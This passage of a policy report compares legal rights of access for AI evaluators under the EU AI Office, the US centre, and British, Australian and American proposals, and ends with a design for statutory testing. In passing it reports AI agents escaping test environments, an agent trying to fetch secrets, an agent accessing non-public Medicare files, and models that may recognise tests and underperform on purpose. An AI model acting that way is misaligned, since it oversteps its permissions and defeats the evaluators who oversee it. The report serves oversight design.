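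But having access to powerful people does not ensure that they will act, as the inspectors' reports on the Centralia mine showed. The centre could also have influence without an informal reporting line. Congress could require it to brief the White House and publish its findings, and require the government to explain in writing why it rejected any recommendation. The White House would learn of dangers just as quickly, but would find it harder to suppress an inconvenient result.

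The centre's purpose is also becoming less clear. Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted private evaluators, whose access the companies can limit or end. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing plays if developers are also being encouraged to hire their own evaluators. Probably the best answer is the classified tests and comparisons across companies that do not want to share their models with each other. Both would be more useful to the public if the centre published at least a summary.

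Testing is also getting harder. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent might book the right flight but make a serious mistake along the way, and a tester who checked only the booking would miss it. To find such mistakes, the centre needs records of every step the agent took and enough skilled people to read them. Its agreements may secure the records, but $10 million a year will not pay for many skilled staff.

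## The EU AI Office: evaluation and enforcement in one body

The European Union has a legal right to the kind of access that AISI and CAISI obtain by agreement. Under the AI Act of 2024, its AI Office can question a developer and test a frontier model, and a bad result can lead to an order to withdraw the model. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which imposes any fines. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The evaluators and the enforcers work for the same institution, and the rules do little to stop information from passing between them.

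### From a question to a fine

If the office suspects that a new model can carry out serious cyberattacks, it may begin with what the Act calls a structured dialogue, asking the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before making any formal demand.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any other information the Commission needs to judge whether the developer is complying. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer's lawyers may write the reply, but the developer remains responsible for it.

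*Article 92* in the European Commission's edition lets the office next evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The office can do this for two reasons. It can check compliance if the written answers were insufficient, or it can investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It doesn't have to request documents before investigating systemic risks.

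Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July to set out the procedure, provides for much broader access. The Commission may demand the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. It may also ask for any access the developer's own employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record the evaluators' activity, so that the developer cannot learn the tests and adjust the model to pass them. However, Article 92 does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before they release a model.

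If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, or to withdraw or recall it. The Act calls these measures "requests", but a developer that ignores one can be fined. The developer may instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

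In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The July regulation lets it keep a model off the market as an interim measure if there is a risk of serious damage and the model's developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act.

*Article 101* in the European Commission's edition caps fines at the higher of €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million figure is the cap only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

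The same cap applies to breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information, ignoring a requested measure and refusing access to a model. The refusal penalty is far larger than the NTSB's $2,058 a day. A single cap is sensible because if refusing access carried a much smaller fine than a safety breach, a developer with a dangerous model might choose to pay it and keep the evaluators out.

### Independent of developers, less so of the Commission

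The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf. The July regulation requires it to consider their independence from AI companies, including whether an expert shares owners or staff with a developer, or has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer under evaluation can object in writing to the choice of expert.

No similar rule separates the experts from the Commission. They must keep sensitive information secret from outsiders but available to the Commission, so an engineer who talks frankly to a visiting professor is in effect talking to the regulator.

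The Act also provides for a scientific panel, which is the closest thing it has to an evaluation body. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members in June. They must be independent of AI companies and may not take instructions from anyone, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 68*. But the panel's purpose under the same article is to support enforcement, and the Commission chooses its members. The AI Office helps run the panel's secretariat under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

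The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 90*). A majority of members must agree (at least 31 when all 60 seats are filled). The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but the 2025 regulation does not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert.

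The panel has no access right of its own. If its members need a developer's internal documents, a third of them must authorise a request to the AI Office, which decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. The Commission can then obtain the documents from the developer. Within the panel, only the members working on that task may read them. The member in charge must promise to use them solely for the stated purpose, but this promise doesn't bind the Commission.

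The panel also takes part in enforcement. When the office acts on an alert, three panel members advise the Commission on the measures to adopt. Their expertise should improve the measures, but a developer could reasonably see the panel as part of the enforcement team.

One appointment may further weaken the separation between evaluation and enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the AI Office had made Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's list of scientific panel members includes an Alessandro Abate. If he is the same person, one of the panel's 60 independent experts also advises the office that decides what to do with the panel's alerts.

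### Confidentiality without a firewall

Article 78 of the Act imposes confidentiality duties. *Recital 167* says that everyone applying the Act should protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. It also lists the Act's effective implementation and the integrity of criminal and administrative proceedings among the interests to protect. These duties keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, but they aren't meant to hide violations from the Commission.

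The articles on evaluations and fines contain no limited-use rule, and neither does the July regulation. The Commission can demand documents and test models before it opens proceedings. The regulation confirms that the limits on access to the Commission's file do not stop the Commission from using information "necessary to prove an infringement". The regulation does restrict the reuse of documents from the file, but this restriction applies to the people who receive them, such as the developer's outside lawyers.

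Unlike the NTSB's law, the July regulation has no special protection for volunteered information. Anyone who volunteers a document agrees that the accused developer may get access to it. If a software company gives the Commission its own tests of a developer's model, the developer's outside lawyers can normally read them in full. This is fair to the accused, but it may discourage a company that depends on the developer for its business from volunteering information.

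Even the structured dialogue has legal consequences. The Commission has five years to fine a developer for a violation. An invitation to a dialogue that forms part of an investigation restarts this period, as does a request for information or access, and the total can normally reach ten years. A developer's lawyers would therefore have good reason to attend the dialogue, even if it seems like an informal conversation between engineers.

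The office must also share some information outside the Commission. National authorities may be unable to finish investigating a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, because they lack information about the model inside it. The European Commission's *Article 75* then requires the office to give them whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. This requirement will probably matter little at first, since the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

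Developers get most of their protection once the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission must send them its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions, but its own employees cannot. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes additional procedural rights from the EU's general rules on product surveillance. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. These safeguards help a developer challenge a weak finding, but they do not stop the Commission from building its case on what the developer told an evaluator.

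### The first requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within a month. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler's firm represents developers, so it is probably better placed to know.

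One of the two sets of requests asked developers about safety and security, including independent outside evaluations and how they monitored models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* but did not name the recipients. The recipients reportedly included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

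The other set concerned copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies. According to Mondaq, these companies had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They now had to answer a formal approach from the office.

Although the requests were titled "Simple request for information", developers of general-purpose models must answer them. Article 91 requires the developer to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. For some AI *systems*, by contrast, the recipient of a simple request may decline to answer, according to Mondaq.

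It is not clear whether the office has since evaluated a model under Article 92 or opened proceedings that could lead to a fine. A fine in the first few months would have been fast, because the office needs time to gather evidence, prepare preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply.

The scientific panel has also begun work. On 9 October it held a special meeting about the monitoring of models, AI systems that improve themselves, and incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The European Commission's November account of the panel mentions this meeting but no qualified alert.

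Describing the start of enforcement, one official said the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). But researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

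### Leverage and candour

Unlike the voluntary systems, the Act bars developers from turning evaluators away and lets the Commission act on the evaluators' findings. Combining evaluation and enforcement also means the EU needs only one team of specialists and the developer has to deliver the model only once.

The drawback of combining the two roles is that anything a developer tells the office's evaluators also reaches its enforcers, so *q* is 1 in the earlier inequality. The possible fine, *F*, is also very large, so a developer that finds a flaw has little reason to mention it unless asked.

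Some parts of the system reduce what a developer loses by disclosing a problem. A developer that admits a problem early may be able to settle it through binding commitments, which the Commission must take into account when it sets a fine. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete or misleading information. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and channels for complaints, and if an employee might report a flaw anyway, the developer loses less by reporting it first.

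It is too early to know how much information developers are withholding. The powers are only a few months old, the Commission has not named the companies it questioned on safety, and outsiders cannot compare the companies' answers to the Commission with what they tell AISI.

By May 2026, before the AI Office's powers began, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access, although AISI had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic may have been more comfortable with a research institute than with a future enforcer. But AISI also had more experience of testing such models, and the Commission's spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. In the same month OpenAI offered the Commission access to a cyber model, according to iTnews'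 *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model*, so the threat of future fines evidently did not deter every developer. These events concerned access to models and do not show whether that threat makes developers less candid about them.

Combining evaluation and enforcement in one body may also make the office's scientific findings harder to trust. The office oversaw the drafting of the code of practice that many developers follow, so its evaluators may have to expose a weakness in the code by reporting that a model met it and was still dangerous. The scientific panel could report this more easily. The panel's secretariat must publish its opinions, but may withhold them to protect trade secrets or the EU's "strategic interests", an exception broad enough to cover an embarrassing report.

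Trade politics also puts pressure on the AI Office. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". Most leading developers are American, so a critical evaluation could lead to a trade dispute. Officials might hesitate to begin one, or outsiders might suspect them of softening the result. A separate institute could publish its findings without having to decide on a fine, although AISI's difficulties in September 2026 show that a separate evaluator can still be drawn into disputes with the US government.

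## Proposals in Britain, Australia and the United States for access by law

The EU gave one office both the right to test a model and the power to act on the result. Lawmakers elsewhere have considered other ways to divide the work. In Britain, a committee of MPs, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research group) and ControlAI (a campaign group) have each proposed a different arrangement. Two American senators put a plan in a bill in 2025, and the Australian government announced its own in November 2026.

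| Proposal | Who could demand access | Who or what would punish refusal | Who would act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of MPs | Independent evaluators, possibly including AISI | Probably a new regulator | The new regulator |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | A new regulator | Probably the same regulator | The same regulator |
| ControlAI | AISI, turned into a regulator | AISI, by refusing a licence | AISI |
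| Australian government | Independent evaluators, mainly the Australian AI Safety Institute | A new regulator | The new regulator, if the result shows a breach |
| American senators' bill | The Department of Energy | A fine of at least $1 million a day and a ban on release | Nobody, until Congress decides |

### Britain: a regulator beside AISI or in its place

In 2024, the Commons committee that wanted to name uncooperative developers also urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*. Ministers later worked on a bill about the public-safety risks of frontier AI, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recorded, but no such law followed.

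In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. It listed the lack of a legal right of access to models separately from the lack of a power to stop their release. The Society for Computers & Law (SCL) reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator distinct from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

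The powers over training and testing matter because several of the 2026 accidents happened while developers or their contractors were testing models. A right of access only to finished models would have come too late in those cases.

Under the committee's plan, developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators "meaningful access" and get a new assessment whenever a system's capabilities, safeguards or use changed materially. This would help with the problem AISI had with GPT-5.5, whose final configuration it could not verify.

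"Independent evaluators" could mean AISI, private firms or both. If AISI gets the legal right of access, Britain will have an evaluation body with guaranteed access and a separate enforcer. If only private firms get it, AISI could still have to ask developers for their models, while commercial auditors would have access by law. The regulator could reduce this problem by accepting only AISI's verification for the most dangerous capabilities. A developer that refused AISI access would then have no verified evidence to show the regulator, and might have to postpone its launch.

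The committee also wants better protection for whistleblowers. According to SCL, former employees told MPs that contractual restrictions and financial disincentives discourage staff from raising concerns. An evaluator with a right to question engineers will learn little if they expect to lose their shares for answering.

The Ada Lovelace Institute had identified much the same weakness in July. It argued that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but remained disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). But it wanted the regulator to have the power to compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when someone identifies a harm. Even if AISI's scientists still ran the tests for the regulator, developers would know that the scientists were there on the enforcer's authority,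 so *q* in the earlier inequality would probably be close to 1.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, wanted an even broader regulator. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* called in September for a single body to set AI policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. The committee pointed out that existing British regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor block releases that pose unacceptable risks. Its main concerns included privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI. Addressing these requires expertise in law and public administration as well as in testing frontier models.

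ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would make AISI the regulator, which would avoid the question of how the two bodies should work together. It proposes three licences, for developers training a model with more than 10^25 calculations, data centres able to perform more than 10^17 calculations a second, and companies building applications on a licensed model. A board, advised by a scientific group, could order the shutdown of a model or application.

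This plan would let the people who found a danger stop it without persuading another agency, and it would keep scarce specialists in one place. But the licences would give AISI a very different job. By a rough estimate, about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. A data centre at the threshold, running constantly, would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to perform 10^25 calculations. AISI would therefore have to license many data centres that could not train a frontier model in any useful time, and its scientists might spend much of their day checking hardware records.

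ControlAI's advisory group would partly separate scientific advice from the board's decisions. It would not create a firewall, because the staff who tested models would still work for the regulator.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates security rules for Britain's most critical services. On 19 October 2026 the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents occur and stop them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details later through secondary legislation, after consulting the industry.

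Commentators disagree widely about what the clause allows. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models. Companies that refused could face sanctions. She wrote that if a British energy company used an American model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers.

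In *Cyber security*, Miller described a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. He thought this did too little, because companies would report near misses only voluntarily, if at all. At his own company, an agent tried to fetch secrets from live systems and the company's defences stopped it, so there was no incident to report. The MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her.

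Both accounts could be correct, because Smith mainly addressed what the government could do under the clause and Miller what would trigger it. If both are, the clause would resemble the American law on building collapses, which gives NIST extensive access but only after a failure. It would help the government investigate an agent that had attacked a hospital, but would give AISI little help before a launch. If Smith is right about critical suppliers, the government might be able to inspect a developer earlier. Much will depend on the secondary legislation.

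The powers she described belong to the government in general and do not give AISI itself a right of access. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer in the House of Lords, proposed three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, partly because he thought a bill covering only 12 infrastructure sectors left out too much of the economy. The government rejected a single regulator. The Lords added the clause on AI agents to the bill, and MPs debated the amended version in late November.

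Smith objected mainly that more regulation could delay British access to the best models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law requiring developers to submit frontier models for testing, so other causes must explain its 7%. The higher EU figure is consistent with her argument, but the EU also has strict rules on data protection and competition, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the AI Act.

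### Why ministers prefer agreement

The British government defends voluntary access partly on the grounds that it wants to build expertise before it regulates. In published evidence, a government witness told a parliamentary committee that ministers had started with expertise, particularly in AISI, so that they could regulate quickly where things went wrong. The witness doubted that "static forms of regulation" would suit a technology that changes so fast.

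A test that is demanding today may be trivial for next year's models, which is a good argument against writing detailed safety tests into an Act of Parliament. The argument is weaker against an access right, which can leave the choice of tests to the evaluator. The NTSB's law, for example, lets the Board decide how to examine wreckage without listing the methods it may use.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. She also worried that incident reporting might apply only to victims such as hospitals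 and power companies. A power company may know that an agent broke into its network, but the developer is more likely to have the records that explain why.

At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed four safeguards to a committee of senior MPs: humans should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit from the technology (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). He hopes other governments will agree to a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit in November 2027, and AISI is expected to publish proposed technical standards for the international talks. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

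Burnham's international plan makes sense because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. An agreement that included the United States would also reduce the risk that an American order would prevent a developer from obeying a British law. However, AISI would have to rely on agreements with developers for at least another year, and developers will probably release many more models in that time. The Commons committee wants ministers to pursue both an international agreement and a British law. SCL reports that the committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 talks, including those on model access, within three months, but did not want the talks to delay the law.

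### Australia: an institute that tests and a regulator that fines

Australia's plan followed an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files linked to an old government website for Medicare data. The government did not learn about this until September. On 10 November it announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country, along with a new regulator to enforce them.

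Companies would have to secure their models throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, report incidents rapidly and let independent evaluators examine their models. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* quotes the ministers' statement that the regulator would "work with the Australian AI Safety Institute" and could impose significant penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that officials said the Institute would carry out the independent assessments and that companies could be punished for not allowing them.

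The Institute would therefore test models without fining anyone, and the regulator would deal with any developer that refused it access. The main uncertainty is who would hold the access right. Parliament could give it to the Institute directly, or let the regulator order developers to accept evaluations by the Institute. If the regulator decides which models to test, the Institute could be unable to investigate a danger that only its own scientists suspect.

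The Institute's role seems to have changed little since the government announced it. In *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expected it to work alongside existing regulators and help them test AI systems. It belongs to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which, like AISI's parent department, may also want to attract AI companies.

It is unclear from the announcement what would happen if a model did badly in a test. If the Institute found that a model could break into hospital systems despite its safeguards, the regulator could argue that the developer had failed to manage a serious risk and impose a penalty. But the ministers did not announce a specific power to block or recall a model, so the developer might be able to pay the penalty and keep selling the model. The government is still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia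 to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*) and could add such a power.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing and how the government would know the testers were capable. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, pointed out that legislation depends on trained people to put it into practice. The staff cuts at NIOSH are a good reason to take that point seriously.

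Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the Australian government had not announced any limited-use protection for what companies disclose in incident reports. Australia already has such a rule for companies that tell its cyber agencies about attacks. A parliamentary committee has recommended widening it for AI, and giving evaluators the kind of access a developer's own employees have. The government's rapid review of the OpenAI incident also recommended exploring protections to encourage reports of incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. The government has accepted the review's recommendations, so some protection may still appear in the bill.

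The existing rule helps companies that have suffered a cyberattack, whereas OpenAI's own agent broke into the Medicare portal. A government will find it harder to defend extending that leniency to the company whose product caused the damage. But the argument for candour still applies, because OpenAI knew things about its agent that the Australian authorities could not easily have discovered.

The review's criminal law suggestions could also weaken the protection that an extended limited-use rule would give. It suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for developers who do not take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, and criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". The existing limited-use rule has an exception for criminal investigations. If Parliament created the new offences and kept that exception, an incident report that the AI regulator could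 not use against a company could still help the police prosecute it.

Mandatory reporting would not fully solve this problem. A legal duty can make a company report that its agent entered a government website, but the company may describe the incident as briefly as the law allows. The regulator might never learn that the same agent had behaved strangely in an internal test two months earlier. A near miss is also easier to conceal than an incident with an outside victim.

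### The American bills

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to handling dangerous secrets. Developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations would have to take part and provide the model's code, training data and weights on request.

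A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, almost 500 times the NTSB's maximum daily fine for obstructing its work. Thirty days of fines would total at least $30 million, enough to matter even to a large developer. The ban on release would probably hurt more.

The bill sets heavy penalties but contains no enforcement power in the sense used in the first section. Developers have to take part in the programme, but they don't have to pass a test. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model even if the Department of Energy found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight, and Congress would then decide whether anyone should be able to block a dangerous model.

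This arrangement could suit a government that needs evidence before it writes safety rules. The 1941 coal mine law similarly gave federal inspectors a right to enter mines before there were any federal standards to enforce. The danger is that Congress might take years to act on the testers' findings, as it did with the mines. In the meantime, the Department of Energy could warn the public or other agencies, but it could not delay a launch because of a test result.

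In early June 2026, President Trump's executive order on frontier models instead set up a voluntary 30-day period of government access before release, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. The period is about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice, but American developers can decline to give access.

Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish information about their models. The draft also includes requirements for independent verification. It would protect whistleblowers and, for three years, override state laws on frontier AI safety. Spencer Fane said it would be the first comprehensive federal framework for frontier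 AI.

The two proposals would also cover different companies. A small company that trained a very capable model before it had much revenue would fall under the senators' bill if it used enough computing power, but might not fall under the representatives' reporting duty. A revenue threshold is easier to check and spares companies that can't afford much paperwork. But revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, so an access right based on it would miss some models that an evaluator should see.

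The override of state law could matter as much as the new duties. If a state gave its own agency the right to test frontier models, a federal law of this kind might suspend that right for three years. Independent verifiers would then replace state inspectors as well as supplement CAISI.

Developers have also begun to ask for binding rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that in September OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation of the largest AI companies, with independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop. The article notes that OpenAI can pay for independent testing more easily than a smaller competitor could. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposal, but not to reject independent testing. OpenAI's support weakens the claim that developers will cooperate only if access remains voluntary.

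### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more access before any law required it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* with a three-part plan for slowing AI development to a "balanced rate", according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI, committee warns*. The first part was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and its counterpart at OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same.

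Embedding evaluators in a company could give them some of the information that is hardest to obtain by formal demand. An evaluator who works near the engineers every day may hear about problems that aren't in any document. She can also follow a model through training instead of first seeing it a week before launch. But if she reports only to the company, the government may be no better informed.

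The companies can limit or end private evaluators' access because no law gives the evaluators a right to stay. A company would probably draw bad publicity if it removed an embedded evaluator just before a launch, especially after publicly promising access. But it could quietly leave her out of meetings or give her an old version of the model. A strict confidentiality clause in her contract could also stop her from warning a regulator about something she had seen.

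Outside testers bring their own risks. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that several of the AI agents that escaped their test environments in 2026 were being tested by Irregular, an Israeli testing company. This does not establish that Irregular was at fault, but a law that gave private evaluators deep access would need security standards for them as well as for developers.

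In November, Amodei included independent evaluators among his principles for AI legislation in a second essay on the subject, according to IBTimes UK. A law could turn his company's promise into a duty, but it would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators. If developers can choose their own, a company that dislikes one firm's findings can hire a more agreeable firm for its next model. The company might not face a penalty for refusing access, because it would still be giving access to an independent evaluator.

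## Designing legal access for an AI institute that is not a regulator

Lawmakers who want to give an AI institute a legal right of access can draw on a dozen existing arrangements, though none serves exactly the same purpose.

| Body | How it gets access | Who punishes refusal | What limits use | When it passes findings on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Legal right to enter, inspect and subpoena after an accident | A federal court; small daily fines in some cases | Damages suits may not use the Board's report | The FAA takes part in investigations | Very weak firewall |
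| NASA's reporting system | Volunteers | Nobody | The FAA may not use reports, or leads from them, for enforcement | Crimes and accidents, with names | Hears only what people choose to report |
| Bureau of Mines after 1941 | Legal right to enter | Civil penalties under the 1952 Act | No firewall | Reports to operators and state officials | Before 1952, nobody had to act |
| NIOSH | Legal right to enter, usually after a request | A federal court | Privacy and trade-secret rules | Every final determination | OSHA can use findings or ignore them |
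| Census Bureau | Compulsory surveys | Statutory fines | Statistics only; companies' copies are immune | Not to regulators | Cannot name a dangerous product |
| CISA | Compulsory reports, once its rule takes effect | A federal court, after a subpoena | Regulators may not act on reports | Crimes, and answers to subpoenas | Regulators can follow leads |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Volunteers | Nobody | No civil or regulatory penalties | For purposes listed in law | Misuse is hard to detect |
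| HSSIB | Legal right to enter and question | Criminal courts, by fines | Staff may not disclose evidence; most proceedings exclude reports | Serious, continuing safety risks, at its discretion | Nobody has to follow its advice |
| NIST's building teams | Legal right to enter, inspect and subpoena after a collapse | A federal court | Damages suits may not use the report | Evidence may go to the police | Start after the failure and take years |
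| AISI | Agreement | Nobody | No statutory limit | Shares with security agencies | Developers can stop cooperating |
| CAISI | Agreement | Nobody | Some contracts protect trade secrets | Officials across government may take part | No published barrier to export-control officials |
| EU AI Office | Legal right to documents and models | The European Commission, by large fines | Confidentiality, but no limited-use rule | The same institution enforces | Developers have little reason to volunteer anything |

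Most bodies with a legal right of access depend on a judge to enforce it. Only the EU clearly has the power to impose a fine that would worry a large AI developer, and there the institution that wants access is also the enforcer.

The bodies also differ in whether they work before or after harm occurs. After a crash or a collapse, nobody disputes that something went wrong. An institute that tests a model before release has to convince people that something might go wrong, which the mine inspectors failed to do before Centralia. It therefore has an even greater need than the NTSB for somebody with a duty to respond.

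An AI institute cannot copy the Census Bureau's strict secrecy, because it may have to name a dangerous model while there is still time to delay its release. The closest precedent is probably England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which has a right of entry and must protect the evidence it collects, with a narrow exception that allows disclosure to address a continuing danger.

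In the design below, advice from a published source appears with its author's name. The rest is inference from the twelve bodies in the table, and no AI institute has tested most of it.

### Which developers and which events

A developer must be able to tell in advance whether the law covers it. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers that meet only this threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which the analysis describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

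The *UK ASI Security Bill*, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, bases its definition on capabilities instead. One of them is the ability to "independently gain unauthorised access to information systems, networks or digital infrastructure". This is closer to what people fear, but somebody has to test a model to see whether it qualifies. The definition also covers breaking into a neglected home router as well as a bank.

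A statute could combine a computation threshold with test results. Developers above the threshold would have to notify the institute and provide basic access, and a worrying test result would entitle the institute to deeper access. The Tony Blair Institute recommends delegating details such as thresholds and model access, so that ministers can change them without a new Act. That seems right, since the thresholds are hard to settle. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, still listed the choice of companies among California's open questions a year after SB 53 passed.

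The duty should also begin before release. In November 2026, California's expert advisers recommended independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing everything at every stage would overwhelm a small institute, so developers could notify it of large training runs, extensive internal use, planned releases, material changes and serious incidents, and the institute would choose which to examine.

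*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) argues that drug inspectors and tax officials can demand confidential information because governments have already decided what companies must do, whereas governments do not yet know whether or how to regulate AI. This is a good argument against an unlimited right to inspect. But NIOSH can enter a factory to find out whether a solvent is harmful even if no rule limits the solvent. A statute could likewise list the dangers the institute may investigate, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, before detailed safety rules exist for them.

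### What the developer must supply

Any fixed list of technical permissions would soon be out of date. A better standard might be to give the institute the same access as the developer's own safety testers, to the extent it needs that access for a listed purpose. The EU's July regulation comes close to this standard, and an Australian parliamentary committee recommended "employee-like access" for embedded evaluators, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

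The statute should still name a few things that developers might otherwise leave out:

- the version they intend to release, with its safeguards
- a version without the training to refuse harmful requests
- internal test results, including those from abandoned tests
- private interviews with staff
- at least 20 business days for testing, as in the EU's code of practice

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that compulsory evaluation is necessary but not sufficient if a model can conceal its capabilities from evaluators. A model might recognise a test and perform badly on purpose. This is a reason to let the institute inspect the model's internals and training records, which may contain signs that the model can do more than it did in the test.

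Developers may also game the process. *An Economy of AI Agents* compares them with banks, which tend to game regulators' stress tests. The institute should therefore keep some of its tests secret and change them often. Knowingly giving the institute false information should be an offence, as similar conduct is in English health care.

### Keeping the weights safe

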